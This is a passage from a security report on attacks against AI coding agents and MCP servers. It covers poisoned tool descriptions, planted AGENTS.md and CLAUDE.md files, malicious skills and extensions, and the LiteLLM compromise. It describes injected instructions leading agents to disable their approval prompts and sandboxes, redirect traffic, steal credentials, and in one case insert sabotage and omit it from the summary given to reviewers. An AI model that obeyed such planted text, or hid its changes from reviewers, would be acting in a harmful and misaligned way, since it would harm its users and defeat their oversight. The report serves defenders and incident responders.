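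Of the 9,215 trials with a valid result, 2,113 (22.9 per cent) counted as successful attacks. The secret reached the canary in only 255 of them, or 2.8 per cent of valid trials. In another 487, the agent contacted the canary without the secret. The remaining 1,371 counted because the agent issued a harmful call, such as reading a forbidden file or calling a tool with the attacker's address.

The headline figure therefore overstates how often the experiment recorded a theft, but 2.8 per cent probably understates how often a real attack would result in one. In 1,067 of those 1,371 trials, the agent called a tool on the malicious server itself, which the researchers had programmed only to record the call. A real attacker would have received whatever the call contained.

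The choice of model made by far the biggest difference:

| Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4 per cent |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5 per cent |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4 per cent |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5 per cent |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7 per cent |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7 per cent |

The frameworks added no deliberate protection. Nine of the 12 set-ups had overall rates between 23 and 26 per cent. Pydantic AI had a lower rate, 16.6 per cent, because it does not load two tools with the same name, and 14 of the attacks reused the name of a legitimate tool. AG2's rate was 4.6 per cent, apparently because it rarely completes the kind of outgoing call the attacks required.

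Responders can use this to set rough priorities. If the same poisoned server turns up on two machines, the agent running Nova Pro is far more likely to have obeyed it than the one running Fable 5. However, a warning from the model in the chat log doesn't show that the attack failed. In four of the ten trials that Claude Sonnet 5 failed, it called the instruction a prompt injection and then followed it anyway.

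The low rates for the newest models may also understate the risk somewhat. All 45 attacks build on published techniques, which the models may have seen in training, and each trial was a single request. On the other hand, the trials ran automatically, with no person who might have refused a suspicious call.

Huang and colleagues tested their own attacks in two real applications, Cursor and Claude Desktop. Attacks that spread the malicious logic over several parts of a server often worked better than attacks confined to one part, but adding a third round of interaction with the model lowered the success rate.

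### Servers that turn malicious after approval

The best-known example is postmark-mcp, a server that let AI assistants send and sort email through the Postmark email service. BeyondMachines' *First malicious MCP server discovered stealing data from AI powered email systems* says that the server worked as advertised until version 1.0.16, released in September 2025. One new line of code in that version blind-copied the developer's own address on every email the assistant sent.

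Koi Security, which discovered the change, described postmark-mcp as the first malicious MCP server found in real use. According to ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails*, the package had about 1,500 downloads a week and was part of hundreds of developer workflows.

A careful user could have approved each email and still had every one copied to the attacker. An approval prompt can show only the recipient and text that the model passes to the tool, and the server added the hidden recipient after that. It could do this without changing the tool's description. The laptop probably made no unusual connections, because a blind copy goes through the same email service as the original message. That service's record of recipients would be the best evidence. A responder would search it for the attacker's address, then read the copied emails to find which passwords, links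 and personal data they contained.

The operator of a remote server can make such a change without publishing an update. MCP includes a message that servers can send to notify clients that their tools have changed, but a malicious server can omit it.

Shaikh and Montaruli reported this problem to the maintainers of the MCP software development kit, who rejected the report. The maintainers argued that users are protected by the host application's review of tool calls, not by a notification that the attacker controls. They are right that such a notification doesn't protect users, but postmark-mcp shows that reviewing tool calls doesn't help either if the change is inside the server.

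### Insecure servers and malicious servers

Published figures on dangerous MCP servers range from about one in a thousand to more than nine in ten, mainly because studies count different things. VirusTotal's *What 17,845 GitHub Repos Taught Us About Malicious MCP Servers* (June 2025) reported that an automated audit had flagged nearly 8 per cent of the projects as potentially malicious, which would be about 1,400 servers. VirusTotal warned that people without bad intentions also publish badly insecure code. Huang and colleagues examined 1,672 servers from MCP marketplaces and identified two malicious ones, or 0.12 per cent.

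The highest figure comes from *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), which scanned servers that anyone can reach over the internet. It confirmed 640 such servers in July 2026 and tested 414 of them, of which 91.8 per cent lacked OAuth, a standard way to log in and grant limited access. Some of these servers use passwords or keys instead, so they aren't all open to everyone, although Padilla's discussion at one point calls them all unauthenticated. In the one scan that counted open servers separately, 106 of 464 (23 per cent) offered tools without requiring a credential. Shaikh and Montaruli cite a separate study of 7,973 remote servers, in which about 41 per cent had no authentication.

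Padilla found 687 tools that could run operating system commands and verified 68 vulnerabilities, including one that let outsiders manipulate a server's database. Shaikh and Montaruli also mention 14 catalogued vulnerabilities that the company OX Security identified in MCP software. In all these cases, the victim is the server's operator or the people whose data the server holds, and the operator has to patch the software and add a login. A login would not protect users of a malicious server, because the attacker could easily add one.

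Padilla's scan covered only servers reachable over the internet, so it couldn't have found the MIOU servers or postmark-mcp, which ran on the user's own machine. It flagged 47 servers for possible tool poisoning. Padilla treats such counts as estimates because they depend partly on matching suspicious phrases, and a match doesn't show that anyone planted the text on purpose.

Of the 464 MCP servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 (41.6 per cent) were gone three days later. Most were probably experiments that their developers had switched off. Responders should save a suspicious remote server's tool descriptions as soon as the alert arrives, because the server may be gone within a few days.

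### Detecting malicious servers by their behaviour

Huang and colleagues built Connor, a detector that checks whether a server behaves as it is supposed to. Before running the server, Connor inspects the launch command for malicious instructions and works out the purpose of each tool. It then calls the tools in a simulated host application and follows the effects step by step. For example, if a tool that should look up flights starts reading password files, Connor raises an alarm and stops the test.

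Connor's designers tested it on 114 malicious servers they wrote themselves, which combine 19 routes of attack with six goals, such as stealing data or encrypting files for ransom. Connor's F1 score, which combines the share of attacks found with the share of alarms that are correct, was 94.6 per cent. The three existing detectors in the comparison did worse. Because Connor's designers also designed the attacks, its score against real criminals may well be lower.

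The F1 score is also a poor guide to how Connor would perform in a marketplace where malicious servers are rare. If two servers in 1,672 are malicious, a detector that wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless servers produces about 17 false alarms for two real finds. That might be acceptable for a registry with staff to check the alarms, but less so for every company that installs a server.

Connor might not catch MIOU, because the payload there wasn't part of any tool. Connor could probably recognise the hidden copies in postmark-mcp, but only if someone ran it again on version 1.0.16. A clean result for the previous version would have been correct, but it wouldn't have helped detect the copies in 1.0.16.

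### Registry vetting, pinning and network limits

Registries are an obvious place to stop malicious servers, but their checks have not been strict. *Beyond the Protocol* (2025) tested three platforms, Smithery, MCP.so and Glama, by submitting a server built like a malicious one, and concluded that their checks were too weak to keep such servers out. The test server contained no working attack, though, so a reviewer looking for harmful behaviour would have found none. The 600 or so listings that Island found a year later are better evidence, because the repositories behind them delivered real malware.

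The same test showed that these platforms link to GitHub rather than hosting the servers themselves, so an owner can replace the code the day after a platform approves it. Vetting would be much more effective if registries kept the exact copy they had reviewed and distributed only that. It still wouldn't protect people who find a server through GitHub's search, as MIOU's victims did.

The table shows which remedies on the user's side would have helped in the cases above.

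| Remedy | MIOU | postmark-mcp | Poisoned description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each tool call | No | No | Only if the user reads the call and notices |
| Fixing the server to one exact version | No, it was malicious from the start | Yes, for users of an earlier version | Only if the poison comes in an update to a local server |
| Recording tool descriptions and checking for changes | No | No | Only if the poison comes later |
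| Scanning descriptions for instructions | No | No | Sometimes |
| Allowing only approved network connections | Probably | No | Often |

"Pinning" refers to two practices. The first is fixing the server's software to one version. This would have kept postmark-mcp users on a harmless release, although a pinned server may still fetch newer versions of the packages it depends on. Users can't pin a remote server this way because its software is on someone else's computer. The second practice is having the user's application record a hash of each tool description at the first connection and raise an alert if the description changes. Shaikh and Montaruli found no framework that does this. It would be easy to add and would expose many altered descriptions, but it would have missed the postmark-mcp attack, which only required a change to the code.

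Signed tool definitions have the same limits as signed models. Signatures would stop anyone other than the developer from altering a server's tool descriptions, but the developer of postmark-mcp could have signed the malicious version as easily as the harmless ones.

Shaikh and Montaruli also tested a simple scanner that looks for instructions, encoded text and unusual length in tool descriptions. It rejected 20 of their 45 attacks and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. Most false alarms came from descriptions with legitimate instructions to use a different tool. Huang and colleagues note that developers routinely include such instructions, so an attacker's instruction can look much like good documentation.

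Network limits seem more promising against malware that runs at launch. A server that checks trading points needs to contact the exchange and perhaps one or two other services. If the company blocks everything else, the server can't download a payload. Blocking only known bad addresses isn't enough, because in 29 of the 36 MIOU repositories the program could fall back on numeric addresses belonging to Cloudflare, which delivers traffic for a huge number of legitimate websites.

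To guard against poisoned descriptions, the limits have to cover the agent and all its servers, because the model may send the data through a legitimate tool. The limits fail if the attacker receives the data through a service the agent is allowed to use, which includes a malicious remote server once the user has approved it.

The protocol itself offers little protection. Padilla notes that it treats OAuth as optional, and Shaikh and Montaruli report that it has no mandatory rules for handling tool descriptions. The pair sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected all of them. LangChain, the most widely used of the frameworks, replied that its framework is meant to pass descriptions on unchanged. Microsoft pointed out that its AutoGen documentation describes MCP servers as trusted. The German company deepset took a similar view of its Haystack framework but promised to clarify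 its documentation.

These answers make it hard to rely on an upstream fix. Each organisation has a defensible reason to leave the job to somebody else, and for now the user's main protection is the model. Shaikh and Montaruli sensibly recommend treating the choice of model as a security decision, but a company that picks a resistant model is still exposed to servers like MIOU's.

### What endpoint tools can see

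Endpoint tools, the security software on users' computers, have a good chance of detecting MIOU. A Python program that starts a hidden copy of itself and a `rundll32.exe` process that loads a file from the wrong folder are the kind of behaviour these tools check for, and Apiiro published detection rules for several of these behaviours. The earlier steps are harder to judge because legitimate MCP servers also start Python and install packages. The log may not show that the process was an MCP server either, so the investigator has to compare its command line with the agent's settings.

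Endpoint software had little chance of detecting the postmark-mcp theft, because it would have recorded a normal program connecting to its normal email service. Once someone has published the compromised version number, the software can find installed copies of that version.

If a poisoned tool description makes an agent leak data, the software may log that the agent read `.env` and then contacted an unfamiliar address, and it may well raise an alert. But as with a poisoned chat template, the log doesn't show where the instruction came from, so an investigator might blame the legitimate server whose tool sent the data.

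If the malicious server is remote, the user's laptop shows only an encrypted connection to an address the user approved. Investigators depend on the host application's log of tool calls. If it doesn't keep one, their best chance is to request the server's current tool descriptions before disconnecting it, and to try to learn what the server did from the company whose mailbox or database it could reach.

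## Insecure development environments

A malicious MCP server or model file does most of its damage through the machine it runs on, usually a developer's. In several attacks in 2025 and 2026, attackers targeted developers' tools directly by tampering with an editor extension, changing an agent's settings, or leaving a text file where an agent would read it.

### What makes a developer's machine a good target

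Developers log in to many systems, and their tools save the credentials. A laptop may hold SSH keys for servers, cloud credentials, database passwords and tokens for publishing packages. A thief with a publishing token can send malicious code to everyone who installs that developer's software.

In VS Code and editors based on it, a project can include a `tasks.json` file with commands that run as soon as someone opens the project folder. VS Code normally asks first whether the developer trusts the folder, but someone who wants to work on the project has a reason to say yes. Google Cloud describes a malicious file of this kind in a folder named `coding-challenge`, a name that suggests a fake test for job applicants. Opening the folder caused malicious code to download and run in memory. Security engines did not detect the file until several days after someone first submitted it to VirusTotal.

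Attackers can also exploit Git, the program most developers use to track changes to code. A project's Git settings can name a program for Git to run, and coding agents run Git in the background to learn about the project. Cloning a repository doesn't copy these settings. The attack therefore works only if the project folder arrives as ordinary files, for instance in a zip archive or on a USB stick, according to Expert Insights' *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack*.

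A coding agent with access to the command line can do nearly anything its user can. The security company Backslash Security demonstrated this with an AGENTS.md file containing an instruction to copy the user's Amazon cloud credentials before every task. When a developer ran OpenAI's coding agent Codex in its unattended mode and asked it only to say hello, Codex first copied the credentials without asking.

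Even files that aren't meant for agents can steer them. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (2026) reports tests on README files, the setup guides that come with software projects. At worst, hidden instructions in these files led agents to send sensitive data to outside servers in 85 per cent of cases.

### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

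In October 2026, Forever Security reported that its software had stopped a coding agent on a customer's computer from installing `function-color`, a known malicious npm package, before any of the package's code ran. In Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, the researchers Gal Weizman and Omer Samet trace the attempt to an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder.

The file was about 13 kilobytes long and looked like routine engineering guidelines. Its length and dull tone helped the attack, because Codex refuses a short request to install the package, according to Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*. David (2026), in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, gives the technical details. The attack works as follows:

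1. The user starts Codex in the Downloads folder and gives it any task. Codex ignores instruction files in folders it doesn't trust, but it treats Downloads as trusted if the user has worked in it before.
2. Codex adds an entry to `~/.codex/config.toml`, its settings file for the whole machine. The entry registers an MCP server for "project tools".
3. Codex opens a second session of itself with the approval prompts and the sandbox (the limits on what its commands can reach) switched off.
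4. When Codex launches the supposed server, the command in the entry installs `function-color`. It does so through `launchctl`, a macOS program that starts background jobs, so the installation runs outside Codex's control.

The attacker used MCP only to start a command. Because the settings apply to the whole machine, every later Codex session would run that command, whichever project the user opened.

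Weizman and Samet reproduced the attack in an isolated environment, and Codex ran the attacker's program in more than 90 per cent of attempts. Most tests used a harmless substitute that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package once. The rate applies only to people who have already started Codex in a folder with such a file, so it does not measure a given developer's chance of falling victim. It is also unclear how much harm the package would have done on the customer's computer. According to David, the campaign behind `function-color` delivers malware to Windows, but `launchctl` exists only on Apple systems.

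Nobody knows how the file got there. Forever showed that a web page can save a file to Downloads without a click, under a name set by the page. David reports that Chrome, Edge and Firefox allow this by default and show a notification, while Brave asked the user for approval. The attacker may have used this route, but there's no evidence of it. If a website did plant the file, it would fail the third condition of the working test for a supply-chain compromise, because it didn't come through a channel the user trusted. The package would still pass because it came from npm.

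Forever's figures on exposure are hard to interpret. In its executive summary, Forever says that about half of its customers run a coding agent inside the Downloads folder. In its summary for security leaders, it says that half of the companies had employees running these assistants, without mentioning the folder. The second statement would imply far less exposure. Forever sells monitoring for AI agents (KIberblick, *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten*, 2026), so it has an interest in the reading that implies more exposure.

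### Redirected agent traffic

Weizman and Samet also wrote a CLAUDE.md file to test whether Anthropic's Claude Code had a similar weakness. They never found this file on a customer's computer. Claude Code sends its requests over the internet to Anthropic's model, and in the file the researchers told it to save a different destination in its settings. They described the new address as the company's internal gateway, but it belonged to a server they controlled.

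Claude Code made the change in about half of the tests. Each of its requests carries the login token that keeps the user signed in, so the server received the token too. An attacker could then replay the token from another computer to act as the user. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) reports that this is enough to take over the account.

The two success rates don't show which product is safer, because the attacks were different, though Weizman and Samet did find Claude Code much harder to fool. According to KIberblick, Claude Code has read AGENTS.md in any folder without a CLAUDE.md since September 2026, so it may now also read a file planted for Codex.

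Forever argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is working as designed. That seems too generous to the companies. They could let an agent follow a project's guidelines but require a person to change its machine-wide settings outside the agent. Claude Code already asks for approval of a change like the one in the test. Neither company had responded publicly by 2 November.

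Criminals have also redirected agent traffic. The Hacker News' *Fake Web3 Accelerator Uses npm Packages to Spread Malware* (2026) describes Apex Accelerator, a fake investment programme for cryptocurrency start-ups that offered free Claude and Gemini credits. Its operators offered developers investment and asked them to run a "due diligence" tool. They had appeared at a large industry conference in Singapore.

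The tool was one of two npm packages that the security company Elastic analysed in October. Both delivered information stealers for Windows and backdoors for macOS. One posed as an MCP server with 18 security tools, and its audit tools returned fabricated findings. The attackers had also repackaged a legitimate coding agent to route its model requests through their own services.

A server in that position can collect all the source code the agent sends. It could probably also make the agent run commands by altering the model's replies. The agent would seem to the developer to be working normally.

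Responders therefore have to correct the false address before they revoke the sessions. If they revoke the stolen token while the agent still uses the false address, the user logs in again and the attacker receives the new token. Correcting the address alone is not enough, because the attacker can go on using the old token.

### Code that runs with the editor

Two incidents in 2025 showed that attackers had begun to use the coding agents already on developers' machines. In July, someone inserted a prompt into Amazon's Q Developer extension for VS Code, instructing the agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon published the tampered version, 1.84.0, but said that a syntax error had stopped the code from working. It withdrew the version and issued a replacement, which was enough in this case because nothing had run.

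The attack on Nx, a popular tool for building software, succeeded. In August 2025 attackers published malicious versions on npm with a script that ran at installation and collected tokens, SSH keys and cryptocurrency wallets. The script also looked for Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q on the machine and instructed them to search for more secrets, with their permission prompts switched off. Some developers triggered the script just by opening their editor, because an Nx extension checked for updates by installing the latest version.

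The script uploaded what it found to public repositories in the victims' own GitHub accounts. It also added a shutdown command to the files that run when a terminal opens. Removing the package left both the public copies and the shutdown command in place.

On 29 October 2026, a tampered copy of the Claude Code extension was available for about 11 hours in the marketplace of the code editor Cursor. Cursor's *Security notice* reports that at most 5,000 users were affected. Cursor updates extensions automatically by default, and the malicious code ran as soon as the extension loaded, even if the user never opened it.

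The code sent the attacker the computer's name, the user's name and email address, and the names, but not the values, of environment variables. It also added the attacker's SSH key to the machine's list of keys accepted for login. It then tried to turn on remote login and open a tunnel to the attacker's server. On most machines the code lacked the administrator rights to turn on remote login, so the attacker couldn't have got in through the tunnel.

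According to Cursor, uninstalling the extension may not be enough, because separate background scripts keep running and retry the tunnel about once a minute. Updating to the next version doesn't remove them either. Cursor and the hosting provider took the attacker's server offline, which stopped the tunnel for every victim, but the key and the scripts stayed on the victims' machines.

Cursor's quick check looks only for the attacker's SSH key and reports the machine as unaffected if the key is missing. A machine would pass even if its user had deleted the key but not the malicious scripts. The company's clean-up scripts are more thorough and report an error if anything remains. Cursor's notice named only version 2.1.313 at first and added 2.1.312 a day later, so anyone who had searched on the first day had to search again.

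Users could not have identified the malicious version by its publisher's name. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* reports that it appeared under Anthropic's verified account on the marketplace. An Anthropic employee said that someone had used access to Cursor's marketplace to upload it and that Anthropic's own systems were not compromised. By 2 November, neither company had explained how the upload was possible.

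The GhostAction campaign used code repositories to reach developers' editors. The attackers had been adding malicious workflows, scripts that GitHub runs automatically, to projects they had broken into. The Hacker News' *GhostAction Attackers Plant Credential Stealer Disguised as Font in 94 GitHub Repositories* (2026) reports that when GitHub took steps to stop the workflows from running, the attackers added a second stage, a credential stealer disguised as a font file and started through VS Code. The stealer persists on developers' machines after the project has removed the malicious workflow.

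The same group sent an open-source developer a fake GitHub security alert. The linked page captured the developer's password and two-factor code. It then silently authorised an application to change the developer's repositories and workflows, and that permission remains in place if responders clean only the laptop.

Coding agents can similarly start programs through hooks, commands that run automatically at certain moments, such as the start of a session. A developer's blog post, *i handed claude code the keys*, describes a worm that added a hook to Claude Code's settings in the project folder. Even after a user removed the infected package and cleared npm's cache, the hook ran again as soon as someone opened the folder or started the agent there.

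### Skills that turned malicious

Agent skills contain instructions as well as scripts, so a malicious skill can instruct the agent to steal for the attacker. In February 2026, Levi's *clawhub supply chain attack* reported nine such skills on ClawdHub, a skill marketplace. One attacker had published all nine, which together had about 6,880 downloads.

A larger campaign on skills.sh, a registry owned by the cloud company Vercel, worked like the rug pulls described earlier. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported the security company Zenity's findings in August 2026. The attackers published harmless copies of existing skills under similar names and waited until the copies had many downloads. Then they added instructions for the agent to collect SSH keys, cloud and database credentials, package manager tokens and other secrets, and send them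 off with details of the machine.

One family of these skills had more than 1.7 million installs. That figure doesn't count individual users, and Zenity couldn't say how many people lost anything. Zenity also found dozens of other skills with malicious or dangerous behaviour, and hundreds of empty packages whose names the attackers were apparently reserving for later.

Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills that Zenity identified. This protected new users, but everyone who had already installed one still had to delete it by hand.

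### Does removing the component end the compromise?

The table assumes that responders remove the component and do nothing else.

| Case | Trigger | Access gained | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | The editor loads the extension | None, because the code failed | Nothing known |
| Nx, August 2025 | Installation, in some cases by an editor extension | Tokens, SSH keys and wallets | A shutdown command and public copies of the stolen data |
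| Zenity's cloned skills, August 2026 | The agent follows the altered skill | Credentials for servers, clouds and databases | Installed copies, if only the registry removed the skill; stolen keys |
| GhostAction's second stage, October 2026 | VS Code | Credentials | The stealer, if only the workflow has gone |
| Apex packages, October 2026 | The user installs the packages | Stored information, a backdoor and, with the altered agent, model requests | Any backdoor or altered agent already installed |
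| AGENTS.md in Downloads, October 2026 | The user starts Codex in the folder | Commands on the user's machine | An entry in Codex's machine-wide settings |
| Forever's CLAUDE.md test, October 2026 | The user starts Claude Code in the folder | Model requests and the login token | The false address and a working token |
| Claude Code extension, October 2026 | The editor loads the extension | Details of the machine; remote login on a few machines at most | The attacker's SSH key and background scripts |

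Removal was enough only for Amazon Q, where the attack had failed. In the customer case that Forever reported, the package never ran, but Codex may already have changed its settings before the software intervened. Deleting the source of hostile code or text seems to be only the first step of the clean-up once that code or text has taken effect.

This doesn't yet show that AI incidents need their own procedures. Responders have long known that malware leaves SSH keys and scheduled tasks behind, and a standard clean-up would deal with most of what the Claude Code extension installed. Wiping the laptop would also remove an agent's altered settings, even if nobody had noticed them.

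Wiping a laptop does not remove the parts of a compromise that are stored elsewhere. If someone has saved a malicious hook or instruction file in the shared repository, downloading the project again puts it back on the clean laptop. Many developers also restore their tool settings from a backup, which may include the false address. A stolen login token continues to work until somebody revokes it with the provider.

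NVIDIA describes an attack in which a compromised library detects that it is running inside OpenAI's Codex and writes a malicious AGENTS.md file. The file contains instructions for the agent to add a five-minute delay to a program and leave the change out of its summary for human reviewers. OpenAI accepted the report but concluded that the attack adds no significant risk beyond that of any compromised library.

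OpenAI is right about the access the attacker gains, since a library that can write a file can usually run other code too. But replacing the library leaves the instruction file in place, and the agent may then follow it and write the same sabotage into clean code. A responder who knows only that the library was bad has no particular reason to look for the file.

### Where to look after the removal

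Responders should read these files in a plain text viewer, preferably on another machine. Opening the project in an editor could run its tasks, and asking the agent to inspect its own instructions could make it follow them. Responders should also save a copy of each file before changing it.

| Place | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Agent settings | MCP servers nobody remembers adding, and disabled approval prompts or sandboxes. Codex keeps its main settings in `~/.codex/config.toml` |
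| Hooks | Commands that run when a session starts, both in the user's own settings and in each project's `.claude` folder |
| Instruction files and skills | AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md in every folder where an agent has worked, including Downloads, and skills that have changed since someone approved them |
| Memory | Saved notes with instructions the user didn't give, especially any added after the compromise began |
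| Editor tasks and extensions | Commands set to run when a folder opens, font files that nobody needs, and the exact version of each extension |
| Git settings | Any setting in a project's `.git/config` that names a program |
| Endpoint addresses | Model requests that go anywhere other than the provider or the company's real gateway. For Claude Code, the address may be in a variable called `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` |
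| Login sessions and authorised applications | Unfamiliar sessions at the AI provider and applications with access to the GitHub account |

An agent's memory belongs on the list because a hijacked agent can usually write to it, and the AgentPoison experiments showed that planted records can steer an agent later. None of the attacks in this section is known to have altered an agent's memory.

The search has to cover every project on the machine, which may mean dozens of repositories. It also has to cover their parent folders, because some agents read instruction files from there. Software can list these files in a few minutes, but a person has to judge the contents. A company that keeps approved copies of its settings and instruction files can compare hashes and read only the files that have changed.

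### Isolated workspaces and short-lived credentials

As a precaution, developers can make the agent ask before it runs a command. Backslash Security says frequent prompts slow the work down and limit automation, while the unattended mode lets hostile instructions run silently. Prompts also wouldn't have stopped the Claude Code extension or the Nx script, which ran without asking an agent for permission.

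An isolated workspace is a container, a virtual machine or a remote computer that holds one project and few or no personal keys. If the Nx script had run in one, it would have found much less to steal. A change to machine-wide settings would affect only the workspace, which the developer could delete afterwards. An agent's built-in sandbox gives weaker protection if the agent can turn it off, as the instructions in the planted AGENTS.md told Codex to do.

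Isolation does not protect what the agent needs for its work, including the source code in the workspace. Claude Code has to log in from inside the workspace, so a false address there would expose its token just as it would on the laptop. To prevent this, the company also has to limit the workspace's connections to approved addresses.

The link between the workspace and the laptop can also be a weakness. Calif's *Vibe Hacking* describes a test in which security specialists broke into a server that was supposed to be completely isolated. A developer was working on it remotely with Cursor, and the specialists found a path through that connection to the company's internal network. The fault was in an extension that Cursor shares with VS Code. Microsoft tells users to connect the extension only to machines they trust, which rules out using it for untrusted code.

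The main drawback of isolation is the time it takes developers. They have to set up each workspace, reinstall their tools and move files in and out, and some work needs hardware or internal services that the workspace can't easily reach. If this becomes too annoying, people will copy their usual keys into the workspace, which removes most of the benefit.

Short-lived credentials are less useful to an attacker who steals them. If an attacker steals a key that expires after an hour and tries it the next day, it won't work, whereas a key valid for 90 days probably would. A developer who had to log in again every hour, at 20 seconds per login, would spend less than three minutes of a working day on logins, although the interruptions might waste more time than that.

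An agent that works unattended overnight is a harder problem, because it stops when its login first expires unless a program renews the key. Malware on the same machine could probably use that program too. Short-lived keys therefore help most against a single theft, as in the Nx attack, and much less against a backdoor that stays on the machine. They don't stop an attacker who uses the key within minutes of stealing it.

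Keeping the most powerful keys off the laptop would help in both situations. Few developers need to publish packages from their own machine, since a build system can do it for them. This moves the risk to the build system, which attackers also target, as the LiteLLM compromise showed.

Waiting a day or two before installing an update is easier than any of these measures. It would have protected users from the tampered Claude Code extension, which was available for only 11 hours. But waiting works only if somebody else finds the problem in the meantime, and the campaign behind `function-color` went unnoticed for about two years. A delay also leaves known security holes open longer, so urgent fixes need an exception.

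It makes sense for most companies to start by isolating unfamiliar code, such as coding tests, copied repositories and new skills. This code carries the most risk, and isolating it disrupts developers little because their daily work doesn't yet depend on it. For established projects, a company could start by making the agent's machine-wide settings read-only for the account that runs the agent. Developers rarely need to change these settings, and the restriction would probably have stopped the planted AGENTS.md from adding its server to every later Codex session.

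## Stolen credentials and repeat attacks

In most of the attacks described so far, the attackers stole keys, tokens or passwords, and the standard remedy is to replace them. In 2026 attackers twice published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a popular program for working with language models, and both times they gained access with someone else's credentials. The two cases are a good test of whether replacing credentials ends an incident.

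### What an AI gateway holds

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program call more than 100 language model services in a single format. It can also run as an AI gateway, a server between a company's staff and the model providers. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026) explains that the gateway keeps the company's keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and other providers in a database, so a break-in on that server exposes them all. Staff use virtual keys issued by the gateway, and an administrator controls the gateway with a master key. According to the security vendor Penligent, gateways may also log prompts, route calls to MCP servers and carry the traffic of coding agents.

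If 40 developers each had their own keys for five providers, the company would have 200 provider keys on 40 laptops. With a gateway, it needs only five, and an attacker who steals credentials from one laptop gets a virtual key that the company can revoke without affecting the others. But an attacker who gets into the gateway has all five provider keys.

Attackers can also steal from badly protected gateways without using a malicious package. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that nearly one in ten of roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet accepted a default master key or required no login.

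### March 2026: from a security scanner to LiteLLM

The March attack began with Trivy, a tool from Aqua Security that scans software for vulnerabilities. According to Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*, a group called TeamPCP misused one of Aqua's service accounts on 19 March to publish a malicious version of Trivy. The group also tampered with 75 of the 76 version tags of the component that runs Trivy on GitHub. Trivy had apparently been compromised before, since Boost Security titled its earlier report "20 days later: Trivy compromise act II".

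LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy as a security check. LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer say the company had not pinned Trivy to one version (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026, *Security Townhall Updates*). All the build steps shared one environment, which contained permanent credentials for publishing releases. The malicious version of Trivy could therefore read those credentials, and the attackers used them to upload two versions of LiteLLM straight to PyPI. They didn't need to change LiteLLM's source code.

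The table combines four accounts: the maintainers' account, LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026); PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026); a timeline from the security company Integrity360; and FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). FutureSearch was the first to report the malware to PyPI.

| Time on 24 March (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:39 | The attackers publish version 1.82.7 |
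| 10:52 | They publish version 1.82.8 |
| 11:48 | FutureSearch discovers the malware |
| About 11:58 | PyPI receives the first report |
| 12:30 | FutureSearch warns that 1.82.7 is malicious too |
| 12:44 | Bots flood the public discussion on GitHub, and the attackers use a maintainer's account to close it |
| About 13:11, or 13:38 according to Integrity360 | PyPI quarantines LiteLLM |
| 15:27 | PyPI deletes the malicious versions |

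In version 1.82.7, the malicious code was in one of the gateway's files and ran when a program loaded that file. Version 1.82.8 also included the file `litellm_init.pth`. Python processes files of this type whenever it starts, so the malware ran alongside every Python program in the same installation, even one that never used LiteLLM.

FutureSearch found the attack because of a mistake in the malware. Each copy started a new Python process, which started another copy, until the computer crashed. An engineer used Claude Code to help find the cause. An MCP plugin in Cursor had installed LiteLLM as a dependency, so the user had not chosen to install it.

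The malware collected SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and the contents of `.env` files. It also tried to install a backdoor on the local machine. If it found a Kubernetes token, it read all the cluster's secrets and tried to install the same backdoor on every machine in the cluster.

### Forty minutes or two and a half hours

The malicious versions were almost certainly available for longer than the roughly 40 minutes that LiteLLM reports. PyPI received its first report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload and quarantined the package 1 hour 12 minutes later. It also counted more than 119,000 downloads. At LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700 installations a minute, even if every installation had fetched a malicious version, there would have been only about 68,000 in 40 minutes.

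The error matters to anyone deciding which keys to replace. LiteLLM published a user-contributed script that searches a company's build logs for the two versions. Its default search window ends at 12:44, almost half an hour before the quarantine, according to PyPI. A team that changed only the date could have missed an infected build and left its stolen keys in use.

### What happened to the stolen credentials

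Dholakia and Jaff say that LiteLLM deleted or replaced every key the attackers could have reached, along with related keys, and replaced its maintainers' accounts. It paused releases and brought in Google's Mandiant to investigate. On 30 March it published version 1.83.0 from a new build system that kept its steps separate. The October attackers used a key that leaked two months after this clean-up, so replacing the March credentials seems to have cut off the access they gave.

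The outcome for LiteLLM's users is less clear. FutureSearch confirmed it had been infected but said the damage was minimal and no user data had leaked. In August, eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* reported that researchers' estimates of the attack's scale varied considerably. According to CPO Magazine, the security company CloudSEK listed cloud credentials, language model keys and gateway configurations among the leaked data. An exposed key doesn't prove a breach, because the owner may have revoked it before anyone tried to use it.

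On 27 March the attackers published malicious versions of Telnyx, a package for telephone services. Akamai thinks they used stolen credentials. These may not have come from LiteLLM, because PyPI traces the stolen tokens for both packages to Trivy. Akamai also says that Vect, a ransomware group, has announced a partnership with TeamPCP, so a company that was slow to revoke its keys may face extortion as well as theft.

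PyPI describes the campaign as a cycle in which attackers steal publishing tokens from developers, use them to put malware into other popular packages, and steal more tokens from the people who install those packages. A company that quickly revokes its stolen publishing token protects its own users and everyone the attackers would have reached through them.

### October 2026: the key that nobody revoked

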